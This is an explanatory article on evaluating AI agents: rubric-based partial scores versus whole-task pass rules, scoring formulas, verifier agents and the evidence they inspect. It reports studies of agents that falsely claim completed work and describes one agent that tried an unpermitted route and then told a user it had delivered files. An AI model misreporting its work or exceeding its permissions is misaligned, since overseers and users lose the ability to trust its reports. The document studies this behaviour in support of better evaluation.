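# Partial Credit and Whole-Task Success in Evaluations of AI Agents

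## What does it mean to grade an AI agent's work in part or as a whole?

An AI agent is a large language model that works towards a goal by using tools, such as a web browser, a command line or an email account. The model picks an action, the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result, and the model picks the next action. This repeats, sometimes for hundreds of rounds, until the model stops. Agents now fix software, build financial models, answer customer complaints and book flights.

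To evaluate an agent, someone gives it a task, lets it run and compares what it produced with the task's requirements. A line of code can check a quiz answer, but checking office work takes much more effort. In *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied the kind of investment-banking task that takes a junior banker five hours on average. Experts had written 67 to 128 separate requirements for each task, and the agents met about two thirds of them.

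There are two obvious ways to turn a result like that into a score. The partial score is the weighted share of the requirements the work meets, from 0 to 1. Whole-task success is a single yes or no for the entire task. The two can differ widely for the same piece of work.

### A worked example

Suppose someone asks an agent to add the third-quarter figures to the sales spreadsheet, write a two-page memo about them, and email the memo to the sales director. The evaluator has split the task into five criteria, each a requirement that the work either meets or does not. The list of criteria is the rubric. When the agent stops, the evaluator finds the following.

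| Criterion | What the evaluator finds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The spreadsheet holds the third-quarter sales of all four regions | All four figures match the source file | Met |
| 2. The yearly totals include the new quarter | The formulas cover the new column | Met |
| 3. The memo is two pages long | Two pages | Met |
| 4. The growth rate in the memo agrees with the spreadsheet | Both give 6% | Met |
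| 5. The memo has gone to the sales director by email | The email is still in the drafts folder | Unmet |

If all criteria have equal weight, the partial score is 4/5, or 80%. If whole-task success requires all five, the same run scores 0. Nearly all the work is done, and a colleague could send the draft in ten seconds, so 80% is a fair measure of the labour. But the director still has no memo, so a score of 0 is also fair from the director's position.

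Now suppose the email had gone out but the memo ran to three pages. The partial score would again be 80% and the whole-task score again 0, though most directors would much prefer this result. The weights and other rules that benchmarks use to combine criteria are meant to capture such differences.

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a practical guide from the AI company Anthropic, uses a similar example to argue for partial credit. A support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to process the refund is better than one that fails immediately, and a pass-or-fail grade hides that difference.

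### What an agent leaves behind

An evaluator of the memo task can use several kinds of evidence. The spreadsheet, the memo and the unsent draft are artefacts, which are things the agent left behind that someone can inspect. The final state is the condition of all files, databases and applications when the agent stopped, including the lack of a message in the sent folder. The trace is the record of the agent's actions and of what its tools returned. Here it would show that the agent saved a draft and never called the send function.

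An agent can end with the message "I've updated the figures and emailed the memo to the director" whether or not it is true. In a similar example from Anthropic's guide, a flight-booking agent may announce a booking in its final message, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared agents' closing messages with database records in simulated customer service. Among failed runs, 45% in the airline tasks and 48% in the retail tasks ended with a confident claim of an action that had not happened. In telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could also check the state of the device, the figure was 3%. That may mean independent checking suppresses false claims, but the evidence comes from one domain with 15 cases. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in personal apps such as email and payments, some agents record "success"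 or "fail" in a database when they finish. Of the failed runs with such a record, 75.8% were recorded as "success". The AppWorld agents ran on models as old as GPT-4o and LLaMA-3, so this figure is not a guide to current systems.

The problem persists in newer models. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve recent models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, to review collections of files. They counted a file as touched if even one line unique to it had reached the model. Even by that generous standard, 67.9% of 1,140 runs left at least one file untouched. In 52.8% of these incomplete runs the agent explicitly claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap. Runs with a false claim of completeness missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for runs that touched every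 file. Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding, partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so these figures should not be read as rates for agent work in general.

Similar results come from different settings. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), four of six text-based agents ended 99–100% of their runs on altered web tasks by declaring the task complete, and 54–85% of those runs had failed. Because these agents declared completion in almost every run, their declarations could not be used to tell success from failure. In the robot-control tasks of *RUIBench* (2026), 82.1% of the failed episodes of one agent, Claude Code, ended in a claim of completion. A separate judge model recognised 70.2% of the false claims using only the last images the agent had received, so the agent often had evidence of its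 failure but did not use it.

An agent that falsely reports success may still have done a lot of real work and missed the last step, as with the unsent memo. One coding agent in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) merged the changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done". But it had pushed to the wrong place, so the pull request (the proposed code change) it was supposed to update stayed as it was.

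### How graders have changed

The oldest way to grade is to compare an answer with a stored correct one. HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark from 2018, uses this method, which suits any task with a single short answer. Even on such tasks, it can reject an answer over a small difference. Anthropic's guide mentions a benchmark that rejected "96.12" because the stored answer was "96.124991…". After researchers fixed this and several other faults and made the software around the model less restrictive, Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 42% to 95%.

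The method does not suit computer programs, because countless programs can do the same job. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) showed that wrong programs often resembled the reference solution more closely than right ones did. They relied instead on unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. Unit tests suit code with well-defined behaviour.

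The question of whether to grade work in part or as a whole dates from 2021, when *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues) published 10,000 programming problems and reported two scores for each model: the average share of tests passed, and the share of problems on which the program passed every test. On introductory problems, the best model, GPT-Neo, scored 14.68% on the first measure and 3.90% on the second. When Chen and colleagues used the same problems, they reported only the second, stricter measure. In their reading, the first existed only to reduce noise when models solved almost nothing. Those scores are now out of date, but researchers still disagree about which measure to use.

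A problem can also have too few tests. Hendrycks and colleagues manually checked 12 GPT-Neo solutions that had passed, each to a problem with only two tests, and found that 8 were wrong. *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* also finds insufficient tests in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real software bugs.

Agents that act on websites need a different kind of check because their work changes a database or page. In *WebArena*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) built working copies of a shop, a forum and other sites, and wrote small programs to inspect them during and after a run. When the task is to ask a New York forum whether one needs a car in the city, the program finds the newest post, then checks that it is in the right forum and contains the right words. Any route to that result counts. The best agent at the time completed 14.41% of the tasks,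 a figure now out of date, and humans completed 78.24%. These checks suit tasks whose correct result can be specified exactly in advance. A program could settle criterion 5 of the memo task by searching the sent folder, but it could not judge whether the memo explains the figures sensibly. Such programs can also contain errors. *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* reports that the customer-service benchmark τ-bench counted empty responses as successes.

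Evaluators turned to language models to grade work that takes judgement. In *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, a lecture on how laboratories test models, Lambert dates this to the chat era of 2022–23, when questions became open-ended. To grade an agent's work, the model reads a rubric and either the trace or text extracted from the files, then gives a verdict on each criterion. This extends grading to reports, memos and presentations.

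But a grader that reads only text can be misled by it. Advani gave five judge models the records of customer-service runs and measured how well they separated false successes from real ones, using AUROC. This is the chance that a judge rates a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. No judge scored above 0.65 under any instructions. Confident closing language made the judges more likely to answer "completed", regardless of what had happened. Stronger models than these judges, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, may well do better, but they still couldn't check files they weren't given.

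The newest approach gives the grader tools. A verifier agent is an AI agent that inspects the work of another, the graded agent, and decides whether the work meets each criterion. It can open the spreadsheet, recompute the totals and look in the sent folder, so it can handle tasks with several files and with side effects such as messages. Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested the idea in *Agent-as-a-Judge* on 55 coding tasks with 365 requirements. They found it far better than a plain language-model judge and as reliable as their human evaluators. Designs differ in how freely the verifier chooses what to inspect. The older methods remain in use, which is sensible because a verifier agent is itself a language model and could report a check that it never made. Anthropic's guide recommends fixed checks wherever possible and model graders elsewhere.

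### Grading the grader

A false pass occurs when a verifier marks an unmet criterion as met, for instance because it relied on the closing message about the email. A false fail occurs when it marks a met criterion as unmet, perhaps because its software displays the two-page memo on three pages.

Plain accuracy is a poor summary of these errors. In the banking data of Dücker and colleagues, 66.3% of the criteria were met, so a verifier that always answered "met" would be 66.3% accurate without finding any unmet criteria. The team therefore reports F1 on unmet criteria, which combines precision (the share of the verifier's "unmet" verdicts that are right) and recall (the share of unmet criteria that it finds).

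If 30 of 100 criteria are truly unmet, and a verifier marks 32 as unmet and is right about 24 of them, it makes 8 false fails and 6 false passes.

- Precision is 24/32 = 0.75, and recall is 24/30 = 0.80.
- F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × 0.75 × 0.80 / (0.75 + 0.80) ≈ 0.77.
- Accuracy is 86%, because the verifier is also right about 62 of the met criteria.

The verifier that always answers "met" has an F1 of 0, but one that always answers "unmet" would score 0.504 on the banking data and 0.747 on a second dataset from Dücker and colleagues, in which most criteria were unmet. F1 values are therefore not directly comparable between datasets with different shares of unmet criteria.

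Cohen's kappa measures how much two judges agree, corrected for chance. It is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by 1 minus the agreement expected by chance. In the example, the human labels and the verifier agree on 86% of the criteria. If each judge gave "met" and "unmet" at random, but as often as it does now, the two would be expected to agree on 57.2%. Kappa is then (0.86 − 0.572) / (1 − 0.572) ≈ 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. The two bankers who independently labelled the data of Dücker and colleagues, with the files open in front of them, agreed on 92.1% of the criteria, with a kappa of 0.82.

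### From grades to training

Developers also use grades to train agents. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks many times, and a grader gives each attempt a numerical reward, which can be the grade from an evaluation. The training algorithm then adjusts the model to make behaviour that earned higher rewards more likely. A grading mistake that would misplace an agent on a benchmark leaderboard therefore affects how the agent learns to behave when the grade is used in training.

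*EnvOpt* (2026) describes a small case in which an agent had to deliver audio clips by an approved route. In two recorded runs, it first tried a route it had no permission to use, and the tool blocked it. In one run the agent admitted the failure, and in the other it told the user that it had delivered the clips. The agent later delivered the clips properly in both runs. The automatic grader checked only the final state and gave both runs the full reward, so training on them would not favor the truthful reply. Smyth and colleagues suspect that rewards for apparent completion caused the overclaiming they measured, but they did not test this.

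This leaves three questions. Are a verifier's verdicts on single criteria reliable? If they are, what can we infer from them about whether the agent finished the whole task? And can the verdicts, or the written critiques that come with them, be used to train agents to do better work?

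## How is a task split into criteria, and how are they combined into one score?

A verifier can only judge criteria that someone has written. The five for the memo task take a few minutes to write, but professional rubrics take far longer. A rubric's wording and the rule for adding up the verdicts both affect the score.

### Who writes the criteria

One way to split a task into criteria is to ask experts. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) asks agents to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. The researchers wrote each rubric with one of the original paper's authors, which took several weeks per paper and produced 8,316 pass-or-fail criteria in all. For *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026), a set of 100 tasks for junior investment bankers, experienced bankers wrote the rubrics after an assessment and training, with an average of 150 criteria per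 rubric.

A language model can draft a rubric much faster than people can. In *DuMateBench* (2026), which covers office work such as reports and presentations, a model drafts each rubric from the task before any agent has produced output. People then check that the draft is clear, covers the task and can be assessed by a judge. The final version applies unchanged to every agent.

A third option is to write one list of criteria for many tasks. *MBABench-2.0* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) grades 101 financial spreadsheets against a shared list of 129 criteria, 93 of which apply to every task. For a new task, someone only has to decide which of the other 36 apply. A shared list also makes it practical to test the criteria. For each criterion that needs a verifier's judgement, the team built one workbook that clearly meets it and another that clearly violates it, then checked that the verifier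 could tell them apart.

A criterion is gradable if two competent people with the files open would usually reach the same verdict. "The growth rate in the memo agrees with the spreadsheet" is gradable, but "the memo is professional" is not. Starace and colleagues kept splitting requirements until an expert could check each one in under 15 minutes. Some disagreements are about convention, such as whether negative numbers go in parentheses. To settle these, Poeltl and colleagues give every agent a set of house standards, but they keep the rubric hidden.

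Some judgements need a scale rather than a yes or no. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) grades 77 everyday tasks, such as comparing products and planning trips, by scoring each component of the result from 1 to 5. The rubric describes what earns a 1, a 3 and a 5.

### Four faults in rubrics and how to fix them

In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built a verifier for web tasks that uses rubrics written by a language model. They attribute roughly half of their gains in agreement with human labels to better rubrics. Four of the faults they found would affect almost any rubric.

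A model that writes a rubric can invent requirements. One task was to find a live music event on Eventbrite and songs by the artists on Spotify. The model's rubric also included criteria for ticket information, event links and Spotify addresses, which the user had not asked for. If a rubric has two real criteria and three invented ones, an agent that does everything the user wanted can score 40%. The fix is to tell the model to include only what the task requires and to forbid criteria about information nobody requested.

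**A rubric can count one early error several times.** Another task was to list the members of the bands NSYNC and Backstreet Boys and find the net worth of the member with the longest last name. The agent chose Timberlake, but Kirkpatrick is longer. A poorly designed rubric would deduct points for the name and again for the net worth. Rosset and colleagues instead grade each step on whether it was reasonable given the information the agent had at that point, so the agent loses points only for the name.

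That is a fair measure of how well the agent worked, but the user still has the wrong person's net worth. Rosset and colleagues therefore give a separate yes-or-no verdict on whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.

In early versions of the verifier, a single model call both wrote the rubric and graded the run. Because that call included the agent's work, the model tended to write criteria that the work already met. For the memo task, such a rubric might ask for "a draft addressed to the director" instead of a sent email. Writing the rubric in a separate step, from the task alone, fixes this.

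**Conditional criteria that do not apply.** Suppose the task is to buy organic blueberries, or ordinary ones if the shop has no organic ones. A rubric that counts both purchases gives a perfect shopper half marks. The fix is to mark such criteria as conditional when writing the rubric, and to drop the ones that turn out not to apply from both halves of the fraction:

score = points earned on applicable criteria / points available on applicable criteria

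In *MBABench-2.0*, people can decide this before the run because a spreadsheet task either has a timeline or doesn't, but nobody knows the shop's stock until the agent checks it.

The rule against invented requirements is hard to apply because users leave a lot unsaid. In one *EverydayBench* task, a user who plans to buy a cabin near Asheville and rent it to short-term guests asks for a quick check of the market. The rubric requires the agent to check whether local rules allow such rentals, which the user never asked for, because the plan fails if they don't. Huang and colleagues include such needs on purpose, and at least three people must agree on each rubric. When a model drafts a rubric alone, nobody else checks what it counts as necessary.

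Benchmarks also differ in how they score an agent that is blocked by something outside its control. If a login wall stops an agent that did everything right, Rosset and colleagues give it full marks for execution but record the task as a failure. In *MyPCBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a desktop computer, the grading instructions treat a criterion as failed if something blocked the agent. Such obstacles therefore lower the partial score in *MyPCBench* but not the one from Rosset and colleagues.

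### Final state or fixed order

All the criteria of the memo task concern the final state, so the score doesn't depend on whether the agent updated the yearly totals before or after it wrote the memo. The checks in WebArena also mostly concern the final state.

*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) simulates a software company with 175 tasks, each divided into checkpoints. Some checks inspect the state of files and websites, and others inspect the agent's trace, for instance the order of its actions. One task has checkpoints for copying a code repository, building the program and starting a server. The evaluator doesn't need to enforce this order, since the agent can't start a server from a program it hasn't built.

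The order of steps needs its own check when the final state would be the same in any order. Suppose the director must approve the figures before the memo goes to the board. If the agent sends the memo first and gets approval afterward, the final state still includes an approval and a sent memo. A grader can detect the mistake only from the trace or the timestamps.

Scoring subgoals in a strict sequence can give credit only for those reached before the first miss. If an agent skips step 2 of 5 and completes the rest, it scores 1/5 under a strict sequence and 4/5 if the steps can be completed in any order. The strict sequence deliberately brings back the repeated penalty that Rosset and colleagues removed. This penalty makes sense only if the later steps are worthless without the earlier one, as they may be when an agent pays an invoice without approval.

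*PaperBench* grades whether the agent wrote the right code, whether the code ran, and whether the results match those in the paper being replicated. Matching results would be enough to show a successful replication, but Starace and colleagues added the earlier stages so that an agent gets some credit before its results match.

A related choice is whether a criterion counts as met if the agent met it at any point in the run. *iOSWorld* (2026), a benchmark for phone agents, tested a judge that looked at each screenshot separately and passed a criterion if any screenshot passed, so one mistaken verdict was enough to pass it. This method gave a mean score of 0.83, compared with 0.70 from human graders. It made 188 false passes, compared with 79 for a judge that reviewed the whole run.

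### The formulas

Let pᵢ be 1 if criterion i is met and 0 if it is not, let wᵢ be its weight, and let n be the number of criteria. Lau and colleagues use weights of 10 for critical criteria, 5 for major ones, 3 for minor ones and 1 for those that are nice to have. On that scale, the memo task might have these weights:

- The memo has gone to the director: 10
- The spreadsheet holds all four regional figures: 5
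- The growth rates agree: 5
- The yearly totals include the new quarter: 3
- The memo is two pages long: 1

The weights add up to 24. The table scores the two earlier runs, the one that sent the three-page memo and the one that left the two-page memo in the drafts folder.

| Rule | Formula | Three pages, sent | Two pages, unsent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain share | Σpᵢ / n | 80% | 80% |
| Weighted share | Σwᵢpᵢ / Σwᵢ | 96% | 58% |
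| Every criterion met | Pass if all pᵢ = 1 | Fail | Fail |
| Every critical criterion met | Pass if pᵢ = 1 wherever wᵢ = 10 | Pass | Fail |
| Gate, then weighted share | g × Σwᵢpᵢ / Σwᵢ, where g is 1 if the gate is met and 0 if not | 96% | 0% |
| Fixed threshold | Pass if Σwᵢpᵢ / Σwᵢ ≥ t | Pass at t = 0.75 | Fail at t = 0.75 |
| Half share, half completion | ½ × weighted share + ½ × (1 if all pᵢ = 1, otherwise 0) | 48% | 29% |
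| Scoring tree | Each parent scores the weighted average of its children | 92% | 67% |

The gate here is the sent email, and the tree has three equal branches, explained below. Only the plain share of criteria met and the rule requiring every criterion give the two runs the same score.

*BankerToolBench* uses a **weighted share** as its main score. An agent can score above zero on this measure without doing any work, so the score is not always the percentage of the work done. In *MBABench-2.0*, an agent that returned the input workbook unchanged would generally score around 50%, because so many criteria concern structure and format.

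Requiring a run to meet every criterion works best when the list is short and complete. *iOSWorld* averages 8.4 criteria per task, and the share of runs that met all of them was within about 2.3 percentage points of the pass rate from a separate verdict on the whole task. This suggests the lists cover the tasks well, although the two methods could have passed different runs.

The verifier's own errors become a problem when the list of criteria is long. Poeltl and colleagues found that their verifier wrongly fails 1.82% of met criteria. If it judges 109 criteria and its errors are independent, a perfect workbook has a 0.9818¹⁰⁹ ≈ 14% chance of passing them all. Their pass rule therefore allows up to one violation among the most important criteria and up to two, three and two at the successive lower levels, but the final calculations must always be correct. Under this rule, a perfect workbook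 passes 94.6% of the time, but some workbooks with real faults also pass, so the team treats its pass rates as upper bounds.

The rule still catches serious problems. One task asked for a ten-year financial model that runs day by day. Only one agent, Claude Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's Cowork application, answered all 130 questions about it correctly. But its workbook had a fixed timeline and broke when important inputs changed a lot. These were two violations at the highest level, so the agent failed the task.

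**Every critical criterion met.** Under this rule, a task passes if the work meets every criterion with the top weight, regardless of the page length. For *BankerToolBench*, bankers reviewed each critical criterion to make sure that missing it would make the work unfit for a client. GPT-5.4, the best of the nine models tested, met all of them on 2% of tasks. Meeting them all does not show that the work is ready to send, since lesser faults can add up.

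**Gate, then weighted share.** A gate suits failures that good work elsewhere should not offset. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-Eval*, use one for safety in a set of 300 agent tasks:

score = safety × (α × completion + β × robustness), with α + β = 1

Completion is a weighted share, and robustness is the share of deliberately broken tools that the agent later gets working. If the agent takes a forbidden action, the safety score and the overall score are both 0.

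A negative weight is a milder alternative to a gate. *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (2026) counts negative weights in the numerator but not the denominator, so a score can fall below zero. Suppose sending the memo to an outsider has a weight of −10. An agent that leaks the memo but does everything else right scores (24 − 10)/24 = 58%, whereas a gate would give it 0%.

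**Fixed threshold.** Lau and colleagues also wanted a pass mark that better separated the models. They asked bankers to rate how close each piece of work was to something they would send to a superior, and set the pass mark at the score that best matched ratings of "needs light edits" or better. GPT-5.4 passed 16% of tasks with this pass mark, compared with 2% under the critical rule, so most of the work that passed must have missed at least one critical criterion.

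Huang and colleagues combine a threshold with a minimum for each component. If component k has weight wₖ and score sₖ from 1 to 5, a task passes when

Σwₖsₖ / (5 × Σwₖ) ≥ 0.85, and every sₖ ≥ 3

The average must therefore be at least 4.25 out of 5. If each memo criterion were a component, a three-page memo that earned a 3 for length and a 5 for everything else would score 98% and pass. If the judge gave the length a 1, the memo would score 97% but fail, because that score is below the minimum for a component. Removing the minimum would have changed the verdict on only 5 of 1,463 runs, because work that averages at least 4.25 seldom has a very weak component.

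In 2024, Xu and colleagues based half of each task's score on the share of points earned and awarded the other half only for full completion, to reward progress while keeping a strong incentive to finish. An agent with 9 of 10 points scores 45%, and the last point raises that to 100%. This makes the score hard to interpret as a share of work. Their best agent, which used Gemini 2.5 Pro, fully completed 30.3% of the tasks and scored 39.3%, so it earned 2 × 39.3 − 30.3 = 48.3% of the points on an average task.

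*PaperBench* arranges its criteria in a **scoring tree**. The top is the whole replication, the branches are its main parts, and the leaves are pass-or-fail criteria. Each branch or leaf has a share of the score of the part above it, and multiplying the shares along the path from the top to a leaf gives that leaf's share of the final score. The memo task could have three equal branches for the spreadsheet, the memo and the delivery. If the memo branch has two criteria, and the growth rate has three times the weight of the page length, the page length is worth 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/12 of the score. The sent email, as the only criterion under delivery, is worth 1/3.

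### What weights are supposed to mean

In *PaperBench*, a requirement's weight shows how important it is compared with its siblings in the tree, which may have little to do with how difficult it is. Xu and colleagues also assign points by importance, and a person who did not write the task checks the points for consistency. Weighting by importance seems right if the score is meant to show how useful the work is. Weighting by difficulty would give the sent email one of the lowest weights in the memo task.

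Assigning numeric weights also commits the evaluator to trade-offs they may not have intended. With the weights above, a perfect memo that stays in the drafts folder scores 14/24, the same as a memo that reaches the director with wrong regional figures and a growth rate that contradicts the spreadsheet. Many directors would much prefer the unsent memo, since a wrong one can do harm. No single set of weights fixes this in every case, because enough small successes can always make up for a large failure in a weighted share.

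A subject with more criteria counts for more of the score, even if no one explicitly gave it more weight. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with equal weights in which an answer that names the wrong capital of France outscores the correct one because it has a heading and a friendly closing. The same thing can happen in a long weighted rubric. Adding ten formatting criteria of weight 1 to the memo task would reduce the sent email's share of the total from 42% to 29%. In a tree, the new criteria would only reduce the shares of others in the memo branch, and the email would still count for a third of the total.

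Yang and colleagues propose asking a language model which criterion in each pair matters more, presenting every pair in both orders, and calculating weights from the answers. On all six of their test sets, these weights gave the higher score to the answer the reference label marked as better more often than equal weights did. The gains were small, with agreement rising from 80.5% to 81.8% on one set and from 72.0% to 76.2% on another. The team tuned the method's settings separately for each set.

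*From Structure to Validity* (2026) reports no consistent gain from arranging the criteria in a tree or changing their weights when the criteria and verdicts were held fixed. Both papers deal mainly with written answers to prompts, so they may understate the value of weights for agents, whose rubrics can include criteria of very different importance, such as sending an email and keeping to a page limit. They still suggest that an evaluator with limited time should work on the criteria before the weights.

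### How the rule can reverse a ranking

Suppose two agents each attempt ten tasks. Agent X completes five perfectly and meets 20% of the criteria, by weight, on each of the others. Agent Y meets 80% of the criteria, by weight, on each of the ten.

| Rule | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| Average weighted share | 60% | 80% |
| Half share, half completion | 55% | 40% |
| Tasks passed at a threshold of 75% | 50% | 100% |
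| Tasks passed at a threshold of 85% | 50% | 0% |
| Tasks with every criterion met | 50% | 0% |

Y ranks higher under two of the rules and X under the other three, even though the work being scored is the same. Moving the threshold by ten points reverses the order.

Milder versions of this occur in real results. Among 19 combinations of model and agent software in *EverydayBench*, GPT-6 Sol running in Qwen Code ranked 17th by average score but 8th by pass rate. It scored at least 80% on 44% of the tasks, so its low average must come from some very poor results on the rest. In *Claw-Eval*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest average score, while Claude Opus 4.6 most often passed the same task in all three attempts.

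Results also depend on the score a run needs to pass. In *EverydayBench*, with a cut-off of 75%, GPT-6 Sol running in OpenAI's Codex passed 71% of tasks at medium reasoning effort and 62% at high effort. With the official cut-off of 85%, it passed 29% at medium effort and 39% at high effort. These gaps amount to seven or eight tasks, with one run per task, so chance may explain part of them. Most rankings were stable, with a rank correlation of at least 0.94 with the official ranking for cut-offs between 75% and 90%. But the pass rate across all runs fell from 54% at a cut-off of 75% to 32% at 85% and 7% at 95%.

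An evaluator who has already seen the scores could choose a threshold that favours a particular agent, or one that makes agents in general look capable or incapable. *AgentTime* (2026) uses 18 existing benchmarks to study how long agents take. It applies a pass rule only to the 11 benchmarks that had published their own. It adds none to the other seven, which include *PaperBench*, because any new pass mark would be set after the grades were known.

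## How does a verifier agent inspect the work and reach a verdict?

When an agent stops, the verifier receives the rubric and a record of the work, which can range from the agent's final message to its whole working environment. Verifiers differ mainly in how much of this evidence they can access and how carefully they check it before giving a verdict.

### What evidence each criterion needs

Most criteria concern the final state. A verifier can check whether the yearly totals in a sales spreadsheet include the new quarter by looking only at the spreadsheet. But suppose the agent must take its figures from the audited accounts, and an early draft of the accounts contains the same numbers. The finished spreadsheet looks the same either way, so the verifier needs the trace to see which file the agent opened.

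Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, used a language model to sort 2,586 criteria from 100 personal-assistant tasks by the hardest evidence each one needs. The model worked from the text of the criteria, and a manual review of 200 labels confirmed 99% of them. The seven classes are shown here with examples that would suit the memo task.

| What the criterion is about | Example | Evidence needed |
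|---|---|---|
| A file or another part of the final state | The yearly totals include the new quarter | Final state |
| The text of the agent's reply | The reply warns that one region's figures are provisional | Final reply |
| The use of a particular tool | The agent looked up the sales in the accounting system | Trace |
| The order of actions | The agent got approval before it sent the memo | Trace, or timestamps if there are any |
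| An action that leaves nothing behind | The agent checked the director's calendar | Trace |
| A claim compared with reality | The agent emailed the memo, as its reply says | Reply, plus the trace or final state |
| How the agent produced a value | The agent calculated the growth rate and did not guess it | Trace, often with the file |

Sanayei and colleagues call the first two kinds outcome criteria and the other five process criteria. They count 2,175 outcome criteria (84%) and 411 process criteria. Which type a criterion belongs to depends on the environment. Their instructions to the model give a sent message as an example of an action that leaves no trace in the final state, but the mail program in the memo task has a sent folder, so there the final state is enough to show that a message was sent.

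A verifier needs both the trace and the final state to judge some criteria. A tool can report a successful save even though the value never reached the database, and the verifier can find this error only by comparing the trace with the final state. The final state can also look correct when the trace would show an error, as when the balance in a saved report is plausible but came from the wrong account.

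The trace shows a run only from the agent's side. In *Claw-Eval*, Ye and colleagues add a record from the other side. Each simulated service, such as an email gateway or a customer database, keeps its own log of every request it receives. The benchmark therefore has three sources of evidence:

- the trace, which the software stores outside the agent's working environment, where the agent can't see it
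- the logs of the services
- a snapshot of the environment after the run, including the files the agent produced

Reference answers and grading scripts enter the environment only after the agent has stopped, so the agent cannot read them while it works. A program checks the tool calls and service logs against the benchmark's 125 safety rules, which prohibit actions such as emailing an unauthorised recipient. A language model judges only the open-ended criteria, such as the quality of a text.

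### Reading the agent's text

Autorubric is an open-source grader that calls a language model separately for each criterion. It has no tools, so it is a language-model judge rather than a verifier agent.

Two teams have compared Autorubric with their own verifiers, but they gave it different text. Dücker and colleagues supplied the full trace, with every tool call and its output. Sanayei and colleagues supplied only the user's request and the agent's final reply in their main comparison, and added the trace only for a separate test with planted faults. This difference matters a lot for the unsent memo, because the agent's reply claims that the email went out and only the trace would show that the agent had just saved a draft. The two papers' results for Autorubric therefore describe quite different graders.

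A full trace is good evidence that the agent wrote a certain number into a cell or added a section, because a single tool call does each of those things, but it is weaker evidence of how a finished slide looks, which depends on the combined effect of many calls. Grading from a long trace also uses many tokens (the word fragments that models process), because Autorubric resends the whole trace with every criterion. In one banking task, each grading call used about 357,000 tokens.

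### Reading the files that changed

Archipelago, a verifier released with the benchmark APEX-Agents, ignores the trace and looks at what the agent changed. As Dücker and colleagues describe it, the process has three steps:

1. It compares the file system before and after the run and lists the differences.
2. It sends the changed documents to an extraction service, which returns their content in a form a language model can read.
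3. It gives the differences and the extracted content to a model, which judges each criterion in a separate call.

A verifier that inspects the changed files does not have to trust the agent's account of its work. If the agent claims to have updated a spreadsheet but did not, the spreadsheet will not be among those files.

The model sees only text or images converted from the files, though, and Dücker and colleagues point out that some properties do not survive the conversion, such as formula structure, layout details and references between files. In the memo task, the extracted text might show a yearly total of 48 million without showing whether a formula produced it or the agent typed it in. If someone later changed a quarterly figure, only a total produced by a formula would update.

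### Following a fixed sequence of steps

Agent-as-a-Judge, which Zhuge and colleagues built for coding tasks, can look for evidence itself. For each criterion, it takes steps such as finding and reading the relevant files and retrieving related parts of the trace, then gives a verdict. Dücker and colleagues describe a workflow that plans its steps before carrying them out, but Sanayei and colleagues ran the default version, which has no separate planning step.

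In this design, often called a workflow, the developer sets the steps in advance and the model fills in the details. That makes the verifier predictable, and it may be enough when the criteria are similar. For example, if a coding task requires the program to save a chart in a certain folder, the verifier can find the file and read the code that made it.

Office work is less uniform. To check the growth rate in the memo, a verifier might open the spreadsheet, find that the rate comes from a second sheet, follow the formula there, recalculate the rate and then turn to the memo. The right next step depends on what it has just found, so a workflow can handle this only if its developer anticipated those steps. The tools can also be too narrow for a new setting. Sanayei and colleagues had to let Agent-as-a-Judge look outside the code folders before it could inspect other kinds of files.

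### Choosing its own checks

Dücker and colleagues used the rubrics to work out what a verifier must be able to do to grade work against them. A language model labelled each banking criterion with the skills needed to check it. Software grouped similar labels into 80 clusters. The model then merged these into nine capabilities and assigned each of the 2,464 criteria to the capabilities it mainly needs. The table gives the share of criteria for which each capability came first, with examples in the style of the memo task.

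| What the verifier must do | Share of criteria | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Recalculate a figure from its inputs | 21.2% | The growth rate follows from the sales figures |
| Inspect the visual presentation | 16.5% | The headings use the company's colours |
| Compare a stated figure with its source | 16.2% | Each region's sales match the source file |
| Confirm that all required parts exist | 13.1% | The spreadsheet has a column for each quarter |
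| Trace a value between two places | 9.2% | The memo and the spreadsheet give the same total |
| Check labels and titles | 9.1% | The new sheet has the name the director asked for |
| Check disclosures and the written argument | 5.2% | The explanation of the growth fits the figures |
| Check dates and sequences | 5.0% | The quarters are in chronological order |
| Apply accounting rules | 4.6% | Refunds reduce sales and do not add to them |

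The number nine has no special meaning, because the model was instructed to end up with eight to ten capabilities. The list is still useful for understanding the verifier's work. Only about a sixth of the criteria mainly require comparing a stated figure with its source, and many of the others require the verifier to calculate something or look inside a file.

From this list, the team drew three design principles.

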